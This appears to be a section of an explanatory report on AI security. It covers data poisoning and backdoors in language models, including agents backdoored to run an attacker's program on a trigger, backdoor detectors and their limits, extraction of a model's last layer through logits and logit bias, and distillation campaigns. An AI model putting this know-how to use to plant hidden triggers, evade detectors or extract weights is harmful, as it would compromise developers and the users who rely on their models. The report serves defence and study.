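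The usual remedies work here too, including an internal copy of approved packages and a delay of a few days before new releases become available. Researchers may well object to the delay, since they often want a package that came out that morning. The delay is probably still worthwhile, because a compromised package on a research cluster may be able to read checkpoints.

### How poisoned examples become a backdoor

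A backdoor in a model's weights is a learned response to a trigger. The model produces it with the same calculation it uses for everything else, so no code has to run where it shouldn't. The defences described so far only guard against such code, and none of them would stop a backdoor of this kind.

The four-word example shows how this can work. Its prompt produced the vector (2, 1), and "banana" had a probability of 1%. If adding a strange word to the prompt changed the vector to (−2, 1), the same output weights would give "banana" a probability of 61%. The model would behave as before for every prompt without the strange word.

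An attacker can teach a model this response by adding documents to its training data in which "banana" follows the strange word. Training on these documents gradually changes the weights in the deeper layers, until the strange word reliably pushes the vector in the direction that favours "banana". Ordinary documents don't contain the strange word, so training on them does little to undo the change.

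The attacker can do this without breaking into the developer's systems, by posting the documents on the web and waiting for the developer to collect them.

### The experiment with 250 documents

Until recently, researchers usually assumed that an attacker controlled a certain percentage of the training data. This would make large models hard to poison, since even 0.1% of the largest K2 model's pretraining data would be 15 billion tokens. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a joint project of Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute.

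The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch, using 20 tokens of training text per weight. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each model's training data. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice that amount of text. With three runs of each combination, this made 72 models.

The trigger was the word SUDO in angle brackets, according to Anthropic's summary. Each poisoned document started with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then 400 to 900 random tokens. The researchers wanted the model to write gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise.

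The researchers measured gibberish by its perplexity, which is high when the model assigns low probabilities to the tokens in a text. A perplexity of 50 roughly means that the model gave each token a probability of 1 in 50, on average. They counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. With 250 documents, perplexity rose by more than 200 in models of every size, but with 100 documents the attack failed.

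The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens in total. That was 0.0035% of the training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, yet the attack worked about equally well on both. The number of poisoned documents mattered much more than their share of the data.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning. They trained Meta's Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. The number of poisoned examples they needed changed little when they increased the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000. Fine-tuning data often comes from outside contractors, so a developer has to consider who can add to it.

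The pretraining experiment doesn't show that 250 web pages can take over a leading chatbot. Its backdoor made models produce gibberish, which is easy to teach and fairly harmless, and its largest model was about a thirtieth the size of the largest K2 model. The researchers didn't check whether the backdoor would survive the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that follow pretraining. In a separate test, where the trigger made a model switch from English to German, further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect. An attacker also has to get the documents past the developer's filters, and Anthropic thinks access to the training data was always a bigger obstacle than the number of documents.

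### A backdoor that survives later training

Hu and colleagues have since tested whether a more dangerous backdoor survives the later stages of training. They poisoned 0.1% of a 100-billion-token pretraining dataset, then used only clean data for the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that turned the models into agents that type commands on a computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent download and run the attacker's program whenever the user's request contained a certain kind of ordinary-looking file path.

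After all the training, the model with 4 billion weights did so for 92.7% of the test requests, compared with 51.9% for the model with 1.7 billion weights and 13.1% for the one with 0.6 billion. When the trigger was a string of rare characters instead, even the largest model did so for only 10.5%.

The backdoor may be less reliable than these figures suggest. The researchers tried each request 32 times and counted a success if the agent ran the command at least once. If the attempts were independent, an 8% chance on each would produce a success for 93% of requests. This is a reasonable way to count, since an attacker may need only one success, but a high figure doesn't mean that the agent usually ran the command.

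The attack also used about 100 million poisoned tokens, well over 200 times as many as were in the 250 documents. With only 500,000 poisoned tokens, it still had some effect on the largest model. The models were tiny by current standards, and nobody knows whether backdoors keep getting stronger as models grow beyond this size.

The poisoned models were as capable as clean ones. At the largest size, they averaged 58.5% on general tests after pretraining, compared with 58.3% for the clean model. They hardly ever ran the attacker's command without the trigger, so a developer who tested them on ordinary requests would have had no reason to suspect them.

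### Can someone hide a backdoor perfectly?

The publisher of a model can do more than a stranger who posts poisoned documents, because the publisher controls the whole training process. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser et al., 2022) proved that this control can be enough to hide a backdoor from any practical test. The paper studied classifiers, which are models that sort inputs into categories, such as loan applications into "approve" and "refuse".

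The simpler method uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that anyone can check. The attacker builds a signature check into the classifier. If part of an application is a valid signature for the rest, the classifier gives the answer the attacker wants. Otherwise it behaves as before. A tester who can only send applications and read the answers would have to forge a signature to see any difference. Banks and governments rely on the assumption that nobody can forge one in a reasonable time.

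A tester who could look inside the model might notice the signature check. The researchers have another method for this case, which works for one family of training algorithms that combine randomly chosen features. The attacker uses the prescribed algorithm and data but tampers with the random numbers. Even someone with the weights and all the training data then can't distinguish the model from one trained without tampering, again under standard cryptographic assumptions.

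Better testing can't overturn these results where their assumptions hold, so no vendor can truthfully claim to detect every possible backdoor in every kind of model. But the results don't show that anyone could hide a backdoor this well in a language model's weights, because the proof for testers with full access covers neither language models nor the usual way of training them.

Poisoned data seems to give an attacker less power. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers an attacker whose secret rule for recognising triggers affects training only through the labels on poisoned examples. If the attacker needs 1,000 labelled examples to teach a model the rule, a defender with 1,000 similar examples can teach it to another model by running the same training. The attacker therefore can't install a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn this way.

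The 1,000 examples are hard to get because the defender has to know which inputs set off the backdoor, and a company that suspects nothing has no such list. Kaneko therefore shows that defenders can work out a rule once they have seen enough of its effects, which might help after an incident, but not that they can notice a backdoor in the first place.

### What current detectors find

Detectors do fairly well when the trigger is a fixed piece of text. Microsoft's Trigger in the Haystack scanner, for example, has the suspect model generate text freely, because the model may reproduce some of the poisoned examples it memorised. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner caught 36 of 41 models with backdoors that produce a fixed output. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but that is a small sample. A scanner that wrongly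 flagged a fifth of all clean models would still have a 1 in 18 chance of flagging none of the 13.

The trigger can also be a meaning that users might express in many ways. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a model whose backdoor responds to obsessive enthusiasm for a fictional world such as Harry Potter's. Only one of 512 texts that this model generated freely was related to the backdoor. The later steps of Microsoft's scanner can't do much if the poisoned examples don't appear, though this experiment didn't test the whole scanner.

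*ToxScreen* (2026) is a larger test, with about 800 backdoored models of 1 billion to 70 billion weights. Three methods that use gradients to search for a trigger never found the one the researchers had planted, though they did find other strings that made the models misbehave. Testing a list of candidate strings and ranking them by how often they caused the bad behaviour found the trigger wherever the backdoor was effective. But this only works if the list includes the trigger and the defender has some idea of what bad behaviour to look for.

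It may be possible to find some triggers without running the model. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, calculated a score for every token in the vocabulary from the weights alone. In all 14 ordinary backdoors, the top-scoring token was part of the trigger. Both models were very small, with around 360 million weights each. The method failed on models that Khilar trained specifically to evade it, although traces of the trigger remained in their weights.

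Developers can also monitor a model while it runs. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites controlled experiments in which simple detectors used the vectors inside backdoored models to detect when the bad behaviour was about to start. The detectors ranked a triggered case above a normal one more than 99% of the time. Researchers had built those models for research, so an attacker's model might be harder to monitor.

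For now, a positive result from a backdoor detector is useful evidence, especially if the detector also finds a trigger that staff can test. A clean result mainly rules out simple backdoors whose maker wasn't trying to evade that detector.

### Three questions about a download

When people ask whether a downloaded model is safe, they may mean any of three things. They may want to know whether this is the file the publisher released, whether the publisher is trustworthy, or whether the model behaves well. The usual checks answer different parts of this:

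| Check | Is this the file the publisher released? | Is the publisher trustworthy? | Does the model behave well? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash | Yes, if the expected hash came from a source the attacker couldn't change | No evidence | No evidence |
| Signature | Yes, if the publisher kept the signing key safe | Shows who signed, but not whether to trust them | No evidence |
| Bill of materials | Only if it includes hashes and has a signature | Some evidence, since others can check its claims | Shows which ingredients deserve testing |
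| Behavioural tests | Almost no evidence | Little evidence | Yes for the inputs tested, but an unknown trigger can escape |

To sign a model, the publisher calculates a hash for each file, lists the hashes and signs the list with a private key. The user checks the signature, then compares the listed hashes with those of the downloaded files. The list should include the settings, template and code as well as the weights, because an attacker could change any file left off the list and the signature would still be valid. OpenSSF released version 1.0 of a tool for signing models in April 2025.

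A signature would protect users from somebody who had taken over a deleted account, if their software checked that it came from the expected signer. It wouldn't necessarily have helped Ultralytics' users, because the attackers had got into the system that made the official releases. Signatures also don't protect against poisoned data. An honest university could train a model on web text that contained 250 poisoned documents, then correctly sign and release a model with a backdoor.

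A bill of materials for a model lists what went into it, such as the base model, the datasets, and the software packages and their versions. It is mainly useful when somebody later discovers that a dataset was poisoned and a company needs to know which of its models used it. The list can't prove that the publisher left nothing out. A company can keep such a list for its own models even if outside publishers don't provide one.

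Deciding whether to trust a publisher partly means judging people, as security staff already do with suppliers. They can ask who would be responsible if something went wrong, how the publisher protects its accounts, and whether it has reported problems openly before. A well-known name is some evidence, but it isn't enough, since the libraries with the Hydra flaw came from Nvidia, Salesforce and Apple.

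If doubts remain after these checks, a company can limit what the download affects. A rival's model that only answers test questions can run on a machine with no network connection and no secrets, where a backdoor would do little harm. A model that grades answers during reinforcement learning needs more caution, because its scores change the weights of the developer's own model at every step. Pretraining text probably needs the most caution, because completely removing its influence could mean pretraining the model again.

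## What can an outsider learn about a model's weights by querying it?

A company that guards every copy of its weights and checks everything it downloads can still reveal information about the weights through the answers it sells. The model computes every answer using its weights, so someone attempting model extraction can sometimes work backwards from the answers to learn about the weights. In 2024, researchers recovered the whole last layer of two commercial language models for less than $20. They couldn't recover the earlier layers, and nobody seems to have published a way to do so since.

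### Exact weights, the same answers, or a few facts

Someone querying a model might want its exact weights, a different set of weights that gives the same answers, or only a fact about its design, such as its width (how many numbers are in each of its vectors).

An outsider often can't learn a model's exact weights by querying it, even in theory. Suppose one model multiplies its input by 2 and then by 3, and another multiplies by 6 and then by 1. Both give the same output for every input, so an outsider can't tell from queries which one a company has. *SNIFF* (2020) describes exact recovery from queries alone as impossible for many types of network. This matters little to a thief, because any weights that always give the same outputs are just as useful.

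A copy can also be useful without matching the original everywhere. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (2019) distinguishes accuracy, or doing the task well, from fidelity, or matching the original's outputs, including its mistakes. An attacker who wants to rehearse an attack on the copy needs fidelity, while someone who wants a good model cheaply needs only accuracy and can get it through distillation, without recovering any weights. Distillation doesn't produce perfect fidelity, because small random differences in GPU calculations are enough to make two training runs end with different models.

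### Solving for the weights of a small model

*Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) describes attacks on services that let customers train small models and query them. The services returned a probability with each answer, and for the simplest models those probabilities were enough to calculate the weights.

Take an invented model that estimates the probability that a bank will approve a loan. It calculates a score, w₁ × income + w₂ × debt + b, and turns it into a probability p with the formula p = 1/(1 + e^−score). An attacker can undo the last step, because the score equals the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). Three queries then give three equations:

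| Income, debt | Probability returned | Score | What the attacker learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 62.25% | 0.5 | b = 0.5 |
| 1, 0 | 92.41% | 2.5 | w₁ + b = 2.5, so w₁ = 2 |
| 0, 1 | 37.75% | −0.5 | w₂ + b = −0.5, so w₂ = −1 |

A model of this kind with d inputs takes d + 1 queries, however much data its owner trained it on. Tramèr and colleagues needed 41 queries on average, which would have cost less than 10 cents on Google's service. On Amazon's service, they copied a model that recognised handwritten digits with 650 queries in 70 seconds, and the copy agreed with the original on every input they tried. (They had trained the original themselves, in their own account.)

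The bank could return only "approve" or "refuse". An attacker would then have to map the boundary between the two decisions by adjusting the inputs until the answer changed. This took up to 100 times as many queries in the researchers' tests. The boundary also reveals less, because doubling all three weights changes the probabilities but none of the decisions.

The same approach worked on a small neural network with 2,225 weights. After 11,125 queries, the copy agreed with the original on 99.96% of test inputs. But the equations for a neural network can't be solved directly, so the researchers adjusted the copy's weights gradually, much as in training. Nobody knows how to solve for hundreds of billions of weights in this way.

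### Why the last layer is different

*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) found that the last layer of a language model is much easier to recover than the rest. That layer multiplies the final vector, h, by the grid of output weights, W, to get the logits, z, so z = Wh. In the largest K2 model, h has 6,144 numbers and z has 250,624. The logits therefore can't all vary independently, and the pattern in them reveals the model's width, which is the length of h.

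Adding "window" as a fifth word to the four-word example shows how this works. For three prompts, the model's final vectors are (2, 1), (1, −1) and (1, 2). The attacker can't see these vectors or W, only the logits in the three middle columns:

| Token | Secret weights (W) | Logit, prompt A | Logit, prompt B | Logit, prompt C | What the attacker recovers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| door | 1, 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 4.22, 0.42 |
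| safe | 0.5, 1 | 2 | −0.5 | 2.5 | 3.23, −0.29 |
| lock | 0.5, 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.99, 0.71 |
| banana | −0.5, 0 | −1 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.99, −0.71 |
| window | 0, 1 | 1 | −1 | 2 | 2.23, −1.01 |

In every row, the logit for prompt C is the logit for A minus the logit for B, which would almost never happen if the columns were unrelated. It happens because every vector of two numbers is some mixture of the vectors for A and B, and multiplying by W preserves the mixture. A fourth prompt would produce another mixture of the same two columns. The rank is the largest number of columns that can be chosen so that none is a mixture of the others. Here it is 2, which is the model's width.

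Real logits contain rounding errors, so a new column is never an exact mixture of the old ones. The attacker therefore uses singular value decomposition, a standard calculation that splits a table into independent patterns and measures the size of each. For these three columns, the sizes are 5.93, 1.52 and 0. With rounding errors, the last would be tiny instead of zero, so the attacker looks for a sudden drop in size. Carlini and colleagues tested this on open models whose widths they knew, and their answers were nearly always within one of the true width. For GPT-2 Small they got 757 instead of 768, because the model uses only 757 independent directions at its normal precision.

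The decomposition also gives two numbers for each token, shown in the last column of the table. These are the secret weights multiplied by an unknown invertible two-by-two matrix, G. The multiplication preserves many relationships between the rows. In both sets of weights, the row for "door" is the sum of the rows for "safe" and "lock", and the row for "banana" is the negative of the row for "lock". But the attacker can't tell which set the developer has, because the recovered weights would give exactly the same logits if the earlier layers produced suitably altered vectors, just as 6 × 1 gives the same answer as 2 × 3. The researchers proved that some ambiguity of this kind remains in all common language model designs.

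The attacker also gets the vector h for each prompt, again multiplied by an unknown matrix. This shows what the earlier layers produced but not how they produced it. The rank method works because the last step only multiplies a short vector by a matrix to get a long one. The earlier layers mix tokens through attention and apply nonlinear functions, so their outputs aren't fixed linear combinations of their inputs. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend the attack to a second layer.

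### What the attack cost in 2024

Commercial APIs didn't return logits, so the researchers had to reconstruct them. OpenAI's API returned the log-probabilities (natural logarithms of the probabilities) of the five most likely tokens and let customers add a bias of up to 100 to the logits of tokens they chose.

Suppose an attacker wants to compare the logit of "banana" with that of "door", the most likely token after prompt A, which has a logit of 3. A bias of 10 raises the logit of "banana" from −1 to 9. Both words are now among the top five, and their log-probabilities differ by 9 − 3 = 6, the same as their logits. Subtracting the bias leaves −4, so the original logit for "banana" was 4 below that for "door". One query can measure four tokens against "door", so a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens takes 25,000 queries per prompt. An attacker who only wants the model's width can measure a much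 smaller set of tokens.

Carlini and colleagues obtained OpenAI's permission to try this on five of its models:

| OpenAI model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of the whole last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Not published | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Not published | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

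OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were right, which is unusually good evidence that an attack on a secret model worked. It also asked the researchers not to publish the widths of the GPT-3.5 models. The researchers did not extract the last layers of the three newer models, and they deleted the data they had collected.

Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) independently discovered the same weakness in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*. They collected nearly 6,000 sets of probabilities from a version of gpt-3.5-turbo, and the singular values dropped between 4,600 and 4,650. Because corrupted answers can only make a model look wider, they guessed that the true width was 4,096, a power of two. They then guessed that the model used about 7 billion weights per token, as most known models of that width do. Both guesses are plausible, but OpenAI didn't confirm them.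 Even if the second is right, the model's total size could be much larger, since a model can use only a fraction of its weights for each token.

The pattern in the logits can also identify a model. Finlayson and colleagues showed that the outputs of one checkpoint of a small open model fitted that checkpoint's pattern and no other, not even those of the checkpoints just before and after it. A developer that suspected somebody was selling access to its stolen model could run the same comparison if the seller's API returned enough information. A match would be strong evidence, but a thief could avoid one by fine-tuning the model slightly.

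### What an API can still give away

OpenAI and Google changed their APIs before Carlini and colleagues published, to block the attack or make it more expensive, but the features it relied on haven't disappeared. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) describes an OpenAI API that still offered token biases and the log-probability of the most likely token. According to *What do your logits know?* (2026), Google's Gemini and several OpenAI models expose scores for the top 20 tokens. Without token biases, scores for 20 tokens out of 100,000 aren't enough for the last-layer attack. But the paper found that top scores can reveal information inside the model that a user might expect to stay hidden, including background details unrelated to the answer.

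An attacker who can set biases doesn't need any probabilities. After prompt A, "banana" overtakes "door" when its bias reaches 4, and finding the bias at which the chosen word changes gives the same measurement as before. The attacker can halve the possible range with each query, narrowing a range of 100 to less than a ten-thousandth in 20 queries. Carlini and colleagues made this faster by testing many tokens at once. Their best version took 3.7 queries per logit, compared with a quarter of a query when the API returned five log-probabilities.

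Until recently, these methods seemed able to reveal only the differences between logits, because adding the same number to every logit changes neither the probabilities nor the chosen word. Chen and Gong (2026) got around this limit in *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition* by exploiting how computers round numbers. In the common 32-bit format, numbers just above 32 are twice as far apart as numbers just below it. If a bias pushes two logits close to 32, rounding can determine which is larger, so the chosen word then depends on the logits' actual values as well as the difference between them.

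If the attacker knows roughly how large the logits are, this method recovers two of them exactly in at most 52 queries. Without a precise range, it took about 119 queries on average for a small Qwen3 model, and it succeeded on all 128 test prompts in each of three popular programs for serving models. The researchers then recovered the whole last layer of a tiny model, again multiplied by an unknown matrix, from the chosen tokens alone. That layer has only 32,768 weights, but recovering it took about 14,300 token choices for each of 96 or more prompts.

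Chen and Gong ran these tests on their own servers, with stable calculations and no query limits, rather than against a commercial service. The extra number they recover is of little use to most attackers, and a developer can hide it by subtracting the largest logit from all the others before adding biases. Hiding every probability doesn't stop someone who can still set biases, and this matters more for API design.

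### Choosing what the API returns

Outsiders can use log-probabilities and logit biases to study a model, so a security review should cover both, even though a product engineer may see them as small conveniences.

| What the API offers | Why customers want it | What an attacker can do |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | It is enough for most chatbots. | Researchers knew of no way to recover the full logits in 2024. |
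| Probabilities of the top tokens | They show how sure the model was. | Measure a few tokens precisely |
| Token biases | They can block a word or limit replies to a fixed list. | Measure any token by pushing it to the top |
| Probabilities and biases together | Some customers need both. | Run the last-layer attack about ten times more cheaply |

Removing biases is the most reliable of these restrictions, but it takes away a useful feature. Carlini and colleagues suggest replacing them with a list of banned tokens, which would still let customers block a word. A company could also allow biases and probabilities but never in the same request, which would make the attack more expensive but not stop it.

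Limits on the number of biased queries per prompt are hard to enforce. An attacker can spread the queries over many accounts, so the company would have to keep a shared record of the prompts all its customers send, which is bad for their privacy. The limit also can't depend openly on the model's width, because an attacker could then infer the width from the limit.

Developers can also hide a model's width by altering its logits, without changing the API. Carlini and colleagues made GPT-2 Small look 1,024 numbers wide by appending random numbers to its final vector and adding extra output weights too small to affect its answers noticeably. *Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?* (2026) proposes a different way to alter the logits to hide the width. Noise on the logits can make answers worse, so the team that evaluates the model should test such a defence before release.

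An attacker who collects a model's pattern can share it with others. Finlayson and colleagues calculated that anyone who has the pattern can reconstruct a full set of probabilities with about 800 queries instead of 20,000. A limit that makes the first attack unaffordable may therefore give little protection once someone publishes the pattern, at least until the developer changes the last layer.

A company's internal interface for researchers needs the same review, along with logs and limits, because it may have to return probabilities and some researchers will want biases too.

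### Recovering whole small networks

Some attacks recover every layer of a network, except for differences that don't affect its answers. They come from cryptanalysis, and most of them work on networks that use ReLU, a function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

A network with one such unit might calculate 3 × ReLU(2x − 4). Its output is 0 until x reaches 2, then rises by 6 for each increase of 1 in x. An attacker who tries values around 2 finds the bend and the slope of 6, and can write the network as 6 × ReLU(x − 2). This gives the same output for every x, although the attacker never learns the original numbers. Larger networks have many bends. The attacker uses them to work out the first layer, then calculates that layer's outputs and moves on to the next.

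The attack in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2020) could recover small networks to very high precision, but part of its computation could grow exponentially with the network's size. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2023) avoided this exponential growth. In practice, attacks of this family still could not get past the third hidden layer until *Navigating the Deep* (2025) improved them. The improved attack was still limited mainly by rounding errors, which build up from layer to layer, and by the computation needed to attack wide layers.

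Researchers have also recovered networks that return only a label such as "dog" or "car". A 2025 attack seemed to make this practical in general, because the number of steps no longer grew exponentially. But *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025) found that some units almost never switch off, and that observing one switched off gets exponentially harder in deeper networks. *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (2026) lists one common type of image classifier that nobody had yet extracted from labels alone.

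Carlini and colleagues gave five reasons why these methods didn't work on commercial language models in 2024. An attacker can change a numerical input x from 2 to 2.001, but can only send a language model whole tokens. Most language models use smoother functions than ReLU, without its sharp bends. They also contain attention and other parts that the methods couldn't handle, they are much larger than the networks the methods worked on, and their APIs return rounded numbers.

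Work from 2026 has weakened two of these reasons, though only for an attacker with unusual access. In *Curvature Cryptanalysis of Smooth Transformer Feed-Forward Networks*, Hasan and Vassilev (2026) attacked the feed-forward steps of small image models that used smooth functions, measuring how the output curved instead of looking for bends. With 8,193 queries to one step, they recovered the directions of its first set of weights, with an average similarity to the true directions above 0.91 (1 would be perfect). After they filled in the remaining weights by training, a model with the copied step agreed with the original on more than 92% of images. Rounding the outputs hindered the attack only until they took larger steps between measurements.

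Their attacker could send any vector directly into that one step and read what came out. A chatbot's customers can't do this, but a company that splits a model between machines belonging to different organisations might accidentally allow it. The connections inside such a system therefore need the same protection as the weights.

Kim and Kim (2026), in *Provably Learning Multi-Head Attention with Queries*, proved that an attacker can recover an attention step exactly, apart from differences that never affect its output. A step has several heads, each with its own way of mixing tokens. With 8 heads and vectors of 64 numbers, the method takes 131,057 queries. It also extends to a complete model with one layer, under further conditions. But the attacker must be able to submit any vector as input and receive exact outputs, and text APIs allow neither.

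### How far is this from a frontier model?

No published attack comes close to recovering a frontier model's full weights through an ordinary API. The best attacks on commercial models still recover only the last layer, a very small part of a large model. In the largest K2 model, that layer would be about 1.5 billion of 379 billion weights, or 0.4%, and an attacker would get it only in mixed-up form. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical use for the layer they took. In 2026, *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* still stated that one doesn't expect to copy a model with billions of weights through queries.

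This applies to known methods, and nobody has proved that a better one can't exist. The amount of data needed wouldn't rule one out. Each token from a vocabulary of 250,624 can carry at most about 18 bits of information. The invented model's 400 billion weights, compressed to 4 bits each, contain 1.6 trillion bits, so an attacker would need at least 89 billion tokens of answers. At an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, these would cost about $890,000, far less than training such a model. The main obstacle is that nobody knows which questions to ask or how to turn the answers into weights.

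## How does distillation copy a model's abilities, and can developers detect it?

Distillation, which means training one model on another's answers, can copy a model's abilities without access to its weights. AI companies regularly distil their own models to make cheaper versions for customers. In 2026, American developers and US government agencies accused Chinese companies of distilling American models without permission, often through thousands of fake accounts.

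### Learning from a teacher's probabilities

Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues described the standard method in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015). They trained a small model, the student, to do nearly as well as a large one, the teacher. The student learned from both the correct answers and the probabilities the teacher assigned to each possible answer.

Suppose the training text is "The key opened the door". Ordinary training only tells the student that "door" came next. The teacher's probabilities also show that "safe" would have made sense and "banana" wouldn't. But trained models tend to be very sure of their first choice, as *On the Efficacy of Knowledge Distillation* (2019) points out, and this hides most of the extra information. Hinton and colleagues therefore divided every logit by a number called the temperature before calculating the probabilities. In this invented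 example, a temperature of 3 makes the teacher's view of the alternatives much easier to see:

| Token | Teacher's logit | Teacher's normal probability | Teacher at temperature 3 | Student A at temperature 3 | Student B at temperature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| door | 6 | 95.0% | 66.5% | 50.6% | 50.6% |
| safe | 3 | 4.7% | 24.5% | 30.7% | 18.6% |
| banana | 0 | 0.2% | 9.0% | 18.6% | 30.7% |

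Student A has logits of 3, 1.5 and 0, and student B has 3, 0 and 1.5. At the normal temperature, both give "door" a probability of 78.6%, so the ordinary loss is 0.24 for both. The soft loss takes all three tokens into account. For each token, it multiplies the teacher's softened probability by minus the natural logarithm of the student's, then adds up the results:

- Student A: 0.665 × 0.680 + 0.245 × 1.180 + 0.090 × 1.680 = 0.89
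- Student B: 0.665 × 0.680 + 0.245 × 1.680 + 0.090 × 1.180 = 0.97

Student B has the higher loss because it prefers "banana" to "safe". Hinton and colleagues trained on a weighted average of the two kinds of loss, where T is the temperature and a is a number between 0 and 1:

`loss = a × T² × soft loss + (1 − a) × ordinary loss`

Raising the temperature to 3 makes the gradients of the soft loss about nine times smaller, and multiplying by T² compensates for this. If a is 0.5, the total is 4.14 for student A and 4.49 for student B. Training lowers this total, so student B learns that "safe" is a better answer than "banana", although neither word appears in the text.

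### What works through an API

A developer that distils its own model has every logit, whereas an outsider usually gets only text. Some APIs also reveal a few probabilities. If the outsider sees only the answer "door", the two students have the same loss again. The outsider could repeat the question, but "safe" would come up in only about one answer in 21, and "banana" in one in 425. The outsider usually gets better results by asking many different questions and fine-tuning the student on the answers, as if people had written them.

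A student model learns more from answers that include the teacher's reasoning. For 17 × 24, the answer 408 gives the student one number to imitate, while the steps (17 × 20 = 340, 17 × 4 = 68, 340 + 68 = 408) show a method that also works for other numbers. Many recent models write out long reasoning like this, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and it makes unusually good training data.

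An outsider can also use the teacher to score the student's attempts against a list of criteria during reinforcement learning. The teacher may output only a number each time, so its developer has hardly any text to hide. The student learns from its own attempts and may become good at things the teacher never demonstrated.

### What the student doesn't inherit

Distillation doesn't copy the filters, logs and account bans that protect the teacher. The student also may not learn to refuse harmful requests, because its developer can leave every refusal out of the training data. Anthropic thinks illicitly distilled models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. That is plausible, although the student's developer can add its own.

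Blocking dangerous questions doesn't solve this problem, because a distiller may not need to ask any. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* (November 2026) warns that a student trained on harmless answers about coding and defensive cybersecurity may learn skills that also work for attacks.

### Anthropic's accusations of February 2026

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the companies allegedly used proxy services that resell access to American models.

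| Company | Exchanges | What the requests targeted | Evidence Anthropic cites |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading for reinforcement learning, and harmless rewrites of politically sensitive questions | Request metadata that led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning and tool use by agents, coding, data analysis, operating a computer, understanding images | Metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
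| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by agents, use and coordination of tools | Metadata, infrastructure, and timing that fitted the company's product plans |

DeepSeek's requests included all three forms of distillation. Some asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step, which produces a chain of thought even if the real one is hidden. Anthropic found MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

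Anthropic made these attributions itself, and outsiders can't check its logs. The company expressed high confidence in them and said that industry partners had seen the same actors in some cases. Fox News' *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts* reports that none of the three companies had replied to its questions by publication. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told Fox News that the companies' gains were "substantial", though Anthropic couldn't measure them precisely.

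### What developers and governments have said since

OpenAI had made a similar complaint eleven days earlier, in a letter to a US House of Representatives committee. According to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American work. OpenAI also said Chinese developers had moved on from collecting reasoning to longer processes that generate data, clean it and train a student model on preferences between answers. Google reported the same month that someone had sent Gemini more than 100,000 prompts designed to make it reveal its reasoning.

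In June, Anthropic attributed more than 28.8 million exchanges to operators linked to Alibaba, the company behind the Qwen models. Anthropic's September report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), raised Alibaba's total to more than 151 million between May and July, according to Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026). The report also attributed over 23 million exchanges to Moonshot in those three months, 12.1 million to DeepSeek in 14 days of July, and 3.4 million to Zhipu (also called Z.ai) in June and July. It named Xiaomi, SenseTime and MiniMax as well.

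The US government supported the general accusation in September. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) named six companies and called distillation the core of their AI development. The agencies added that the Chinese government probably knew. The details need some caution because the dates conflict. The agencies list GPT-5 among the models DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but GPT-5 came out in August 2025, after that period and after the early 2025 release date they give for R1.

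China has rejected the accusations, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026). Moonshot denied in July that its Kimi K3 model came from distillation. Z.ai didn't immediately respond when Reuters asked for comment in October.

The developers' totals remain unverified. SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* (2026), a report from an American think tank worried about Chinese distillation, warns that they are allegations and cover different periods. The totals can't simply be added together, because Anthropic's June and September figures for Alibaba overlap.

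### Why limits on each account fail

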